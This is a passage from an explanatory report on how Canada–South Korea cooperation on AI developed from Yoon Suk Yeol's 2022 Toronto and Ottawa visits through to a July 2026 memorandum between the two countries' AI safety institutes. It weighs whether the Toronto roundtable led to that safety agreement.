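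Several newer links are harder to connect to the agreements. In June 2025 the faculty mentioned a new Korea–Canada centre for cooperation on AI and manufacturing, led by Chi-Guhn Lee, a professor in the department that teaches the IITP students. A month later the university and a South Korean state agency, the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology, held a joint seminar on subjects including robotics, AI for cars and deepfake detection, according to the University of Toronto's *Korea-Canada AI Technology Joint Seminar* (2025).

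Canada has also begun to pay for travel in the other direction. The Government of Canada's *Resilient and Sustainable Futures* (2026) records a $520,000 grant for the university to send at least 42 researchers and students to India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea by mid-2028. AI is only one of the fields covered, and the grant is part of Canada's strategy for the whole Indo-Pacific region.

The most prominent of the later agreements is between Vector and South Korea's National AI Research Lab, which connects the country's AI researchers with institutions abroad. Their directors signed an MOU in Seoul on 5 July 2026, at a workshop with researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute, and planned researcher exchanges and joint projects. These plans are closer to open-ended research than anything in the three 2022 agreements. Neither side has published a budget, and after five months it is too early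 to expect results.

None of the institutions involved attributes these later links to Yoon's visit. Markus Bussmann, chair of the engineering department, described the IITP programme, the KAIST doctorate and the manufacturing centre as parts of one growing relationship with South Korea, but did not say that one had led to another. It's plausible that the student programme helped, since the same department runs all three and would have got to know South Korean officials through it.

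The Vector Institute (2026) connects the 2026 memorandum to January 2026, when the two governments deepened their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership and named AI as a key sector. It does not mention KT or Yoon. The governments had created that partnership in Ottawa the day after the roundtable, so the memorandum is indirectly linked to Yoon's trip through his summit with Trudeau, not through the agreements made in Toronto.

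## The Ottawa statement and the later turn to AI rules and safety

Yoon and Trudeau met in Ottawa on 23 September 2022, the day after the Toronto roundtable, and raised their countries' "strategic partnership" to a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership. This is a diplomatic rank, not a treaty. Its value for AI depended on what the two leaders put in their joint statement and how later ministers acted on it.

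The joint statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published the same day, has five priorities: democracy and human rights, defence, the economy, climate and energy, and health and culture. AI comes up in a single sentence, in a passage about the economy. The leaders promised closer cooperation in emerging technologies such as AI and the mobile networks that will follow 5G. They said the two countries would be "exploring future opportunities for bilateral collaboration on AI" and would look for "mechanisms to drive collaborative innovation". The statement contains no AI budget, programme or proposed rule. It also does not mention the roundtable or the digital order that Yoon had called for two days earlier.

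The leaders were more definite about minerals and batteries. They agreed to draw up a memorandum on critical minerals and clean energy "in the coming months", and their governments signed it the following May. They also renewed a memorandum on defence materials and created an annual dialogue on climate change. The nearest they came to a practical step on AI was a promise to strengthen the two countries' joint committee on science, technology and innovation. That committee met in 2024 and agreed to write a joint action plan for 2024 to 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada (2024).

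In a separate summary of the Ottawa meeting, the Prime Minister of Canada mentioned coal, carbon pricing and sanctions on Russia, but not AI. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Remarks during a joint press conference with President of South Korea*, Trudeau grouped AI with minerals and batteries and said the two men had discussed "the responsible development of artificial intelligence technologies". He then talked about Canada's competitive advantage and well-paid jobs. His example of good results was a battery factory that LG Energy Solution was building in Canada with the carmaker Stellantis.

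Yoon gave AI more prominence. In his press statement, which Lee printed in full, he called Canada "an AI advanced country" and Korea "a digital innovation nation", and said the two had promised to cooperate on "global digital transformation". As in Toronto, he argued that the two countries' strengths complement each other. In Ottawa he presented this as a way to create "growth engines for future industries", which was a case for doing business together and had no obvious bearing on rules.

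The argument works better for minerals than for AI. A Canadian mine can sell lithium to a Korean battery maker at a price both sides understand, but combining one country's AI research with another's digital industry requires sharing people, data and software, and agreeing on who owns the results. Experts from the two countries were still asking for agreement on these points in 2025.

### From New York to the Seoul summit

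Yoon pursued his digital order mostly elsewhere. In June 2023, at the Sorbonne in Paris, he proposed an international organisation, preferably led by the UN, to write rules for digital ethics (Yoon, 2023, *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*). He also wanted violations "strictly sanctioned", whereas nine months earlier he had asked for voluntary norms. He cited the New York Initiative but not Toronto or Canada. AsiaNews' *Yoon proposes a body to develop digital rules* links the proposal to South Korea's bid to hold the 2030 World Expo in Busan, which Yoon was in Paris to promote.

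The Digital Bill of Rights followed that September. Digital Watch's *South Korea's Digital Bill of Right* summarises its 28 articles, some of which are much more specific than anything in the New York Initiative. For example, people should be able to correct or delete their personal data and to ask for a non-digital alternative to a public service. The charter is not legally binding, according to Daum's *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*. Yoon (2023) presented its principles at NYU in *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, and said he had discussed the digital order at Davos, Harvard and the Sorbonne, "among other venues". Asia Economy's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* has a longer list that includes the G20 and the UN, but it also omits Toronto.

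In *새로운 사회계약과 디지털 권리장전* ("A new social contract and the Digital Bill of Rights"), 조 (2024) argued that the charter would remain a declaration unless the government tied it to concrete plans in each field. The science ministry promised follow-up laws, including one on AI, and South Korea's parliament passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024. South Korea therefore had binding domestic rules before there was anything like the international body Yoon had proposed in Paris.

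Yoon's largest event on the subject was the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which he hosted jointly with Britain as a follow-up to Britain's November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, added a plan for a South Korean AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI systems and studies their risks. He said it would be a "node" in a global network, and praised Britain and the United States for setting up such institutes. He traced his interest in digital norms to speeches at the UN, NYU and the Sorbonne, and again did not mention Toronto or Canada.

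These omissions don't prove that Yoon learned nothing in Toronto that he later used. A speechwriter may simply think that Davos and Harvard sound better. But his office had described the Toronto visit as the first step in carrying out the New York Initiative, and within a year Yoon was leaving that step out of his account. He still included New York, and the Asia Business Daily reports that at the 2023 forum South Korea planned to put 45 billion won (about $34 million) over five years into an AI partnership with NYU, with a matching contribution from the American side. Neither government had attached a comparable sum to the Ottawa statement.

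### What the two governments added

Trudeau visited Seoul in May 2023. In a joint statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, he and Yoon committed to "the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence" and agreed to help strengthen multilateral governance of AI and quantum technology. They put these commitments in a part of the statement about democracy and disinformation, whereas in 2022 they had treated AI only as an economic matter. The 2023 statement also listed AI among the sectors for "commercial exchanges".

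ChatGPT's release between the two statements probably explains much of the difference. The leaders may also have been building on older work. They wrote that they "reiterated" their commitment to responsible AI, and named the Global Partnership on AI as a place to pursue it. Canada and France had launched that partnership in 2020 with South Korea as a founding member, so Canada and South Korea were already discussing responsible AI there two years before Yoon went to Toronto.

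A year later Trudeau joined the Seoul summit by video. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, he endorsed the leaders' joint declaration on AI governance and pointed to 50 million Canadian dollars in that year's budget for a Canadian AI safety institute. Governments at the summit also announced an international network of such institutes, with Canada as a founding member, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Canadian and South Korean institutes both opened in November 2024.

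Cooperation between the two governments moved more slowly. In 2023 Yoon and Trudeau told their foreign ministers to write an Action Plan for the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership. Mélanie Joly, then Canada's foreign minister, launched it in Seoul in July 2024 with her counterpart Cho Tae-yul, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Joly deepens ties with Republic of Korea* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Action Plan* (2024) mentions AI once, where the ministers promised to "explore bilateral discussions" on the governance, norms and standards of AI and other emerging technologies.

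That is a very cautious promise, because the ministers had not yet committed even to holding the discussions. They described the plan's initiatives as "aspirational". Their list of the partnership's achievements since September 2022 included agreements on minerals, defence research, climate change and working holidays, but nothing on AI. Still, they placed AI under the heading of democracy and human rights, which is where Yoon's digital order would belong.

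### New governments and the 2025 dialogue

Both leaders left office within a year. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April, and Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed in June. The two countries' later agreements come from governments that had no part in the Toronto visit. According to the Canadian Prime Minister's office, Carney and Lee reaffirmed the partnership when they met in October 2025 and added a new agreement on security and defence.

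On 9 July 2025, Canadian and South Korean officials, company representatives and academics met in Seoul for a dialogue on AI. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada) organised it with the Canadian embassy and a South Korean policy institute, and later published an account of what held cooperation back. Participants wanted the two countries to align their rules on intellectual property and on moving data across borders, and to adopt common technical standards so that Korean hardware and Canadian software would work together.

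The participants complained more generally that the two governments had carried out little of what they had discussed. They asked for a working group, an annual summit and visits by leaders "tied to concrete deliverables", and suggested Canada's AI agreements with Britain as a model. They repeated Yoon's argument that the countries complement each other, with Canada strong in basic research and South Korea in hardware. They also proposed that Canadian data centres use South Korean AI chips, much as SK Telecom had hoped the University of Toronto would.

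Speakers at this meeting warned against "fear-based" regulation, and the participants recommended a middle way between safety and faster adoption, though safety was not their main interest. Canada's government was leaning the same way. It chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2025, and a background note by APF Canada describes the G7 leaders' statement on AI that year as "backing away from language on AI safety". Both governments mostly wanted people and companies to use more AI in this period, which makes it hard to trace a straight line from the responsible AI of May 2023 to the safety agreement of July 2026.

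Deepening the partnership in January 2026 did little to change that. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea strengthen ties in key industrial sectors* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that Joly, by then industry minister, discussed with a South Korean delegation. But the memorandum she signed is about cars, with provisions on batteries and minerals. Global News linked the memorandum to American tariffs, which had forced Canada to look for other trading partners.

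AI safety came up again a month later, when the two countries' foreign and defence ministers met in Ottawa. In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement* (2026), the ministers called AI safety, security and trustworthiness "defining elements of global stability". They promised to cooperate on AI policy and standards and on preventing "malicious or destabilizing uses" of advanced technology, and agreed to update the 2024 Action Plan. The statement was much stronger on AI than the 2022 text, though the three results the ministers listed at the end all concerned defence.

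### The agreement between the safety institutes

The two governments' first agreement devoted to AI safety came in July 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announced on 8 July that the two safety institutes would consult regularly, exchange information on AI risks and on their testing tools and methods, and support common international standards for evaluating frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The agreement also covers content that AI has generated or heavily altered, technical safeguards, and tools for overseeing AI systems.

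Common standards matter because the result of a safety test depends on how the tester runs it. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, an institute might give it a set of requests and score the replies. The score can change with the wording of the requests, the language, the number of attempts, the other software the model may use, and the credit given for a partly useful answer. Two careful institutes can therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it is safe. If they agree on these choices, each can use the other's results, and the Canadian institute is less likely to miss, for example, a weakness that appears only in Korean.

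The department announced no budget, end date or first joint test. The memorandum also doesn't create the kind of rules Yoon wanted. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads the South Korean institute, said it saw itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa". Yoon had asked for norms about freedom, fair access and the digital divide, while the institutes focus mainly on measuring what advanced systems can do and how they might cause harm. The one overlap is information sharing. In Paris and again in New York in 2023, Yoon asked governments to share information about digital risks promptly, and the institutes have now agreed to do roughly that for AI.

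Both countries were signing similar agreements with others. Canada had concluded one with Australia that March. Its terms, as listed by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, are very close to those with South Korea and also cover exchanging information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations. In October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed a partnership that goes somewhat further by covering possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

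South Korea became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, as IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported in June. The same month, the country's standards agency signed a memorandum on AI with its counterparts in Canada, Singapore, Britain and Australia. According to Jhoo's *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026), the five hoped to gain more influence over international AI rules while the United States and China compete.

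### Did the safety agreement begin in Toronto?

Yoon went to Toronto to talk about AI that protects freedom and human rights, and the next day Trudeau said the two of them had discussed responsible AI development. That idea appeared in their joint statement eight months later, in the Action Plan in 2024 and in the ministers' promises of February 2026. It outlasted both leaders' time in office, so it was arguably more than a courtesy to a visitor. CIFAR also links the roundtable to the later work on safety, since its representative Elissa Strome sat on the panel with Yoon and it now runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute.

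But most of this evidence concerns the Ottawa summit, not the roundtable. "Emerging technologies" were already on the summit's agenda, so the leaders would probably have included a sentence about AI in their statement even if Yoon had never visited the university. A simpler explanation for CIFAR's role is that it was in charge of the national AI strategy, which made it an obvious choice to manage safety research.

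The safety agenda may instead have come from events after the visit. ChatGPT made AI a concern for heads of government. In 2023, Hinton and other prominent researchers began to warn of catastrophe, and Britain held the Bletchley summit that autumn. Governments then set up safety institutes and linked them in a network. Once Canada and South Korea each had an institute in that network, an agreement between them was a fairly natural next step. Unlike the Toronto account, this one also explains why Canada has such similar terms with Australia.

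The later events are the better explanation. Nobody quoted in the July 2026 announcement mentioned Toronto, Yoon or the 2022 partnership, and officials usually cite the history behind an agreement when they announce it. The partnership may have made the agreement easier to reach by giving officials regular reasons to meet. That contribution would be real but hard to detect from outside, and the cautious wording of the Action Plan suggests it was small until 2026.

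Yoon has a stronger claim to a part in the later turn to AI safety than the Toronto roundtable does. He co-hosted the summit at which governments announced the network of safety institutes, and he committed South Korea to building an institute of its own. By his own account, the steps that led him to that summit took place at the UN, in New York and in Paris.
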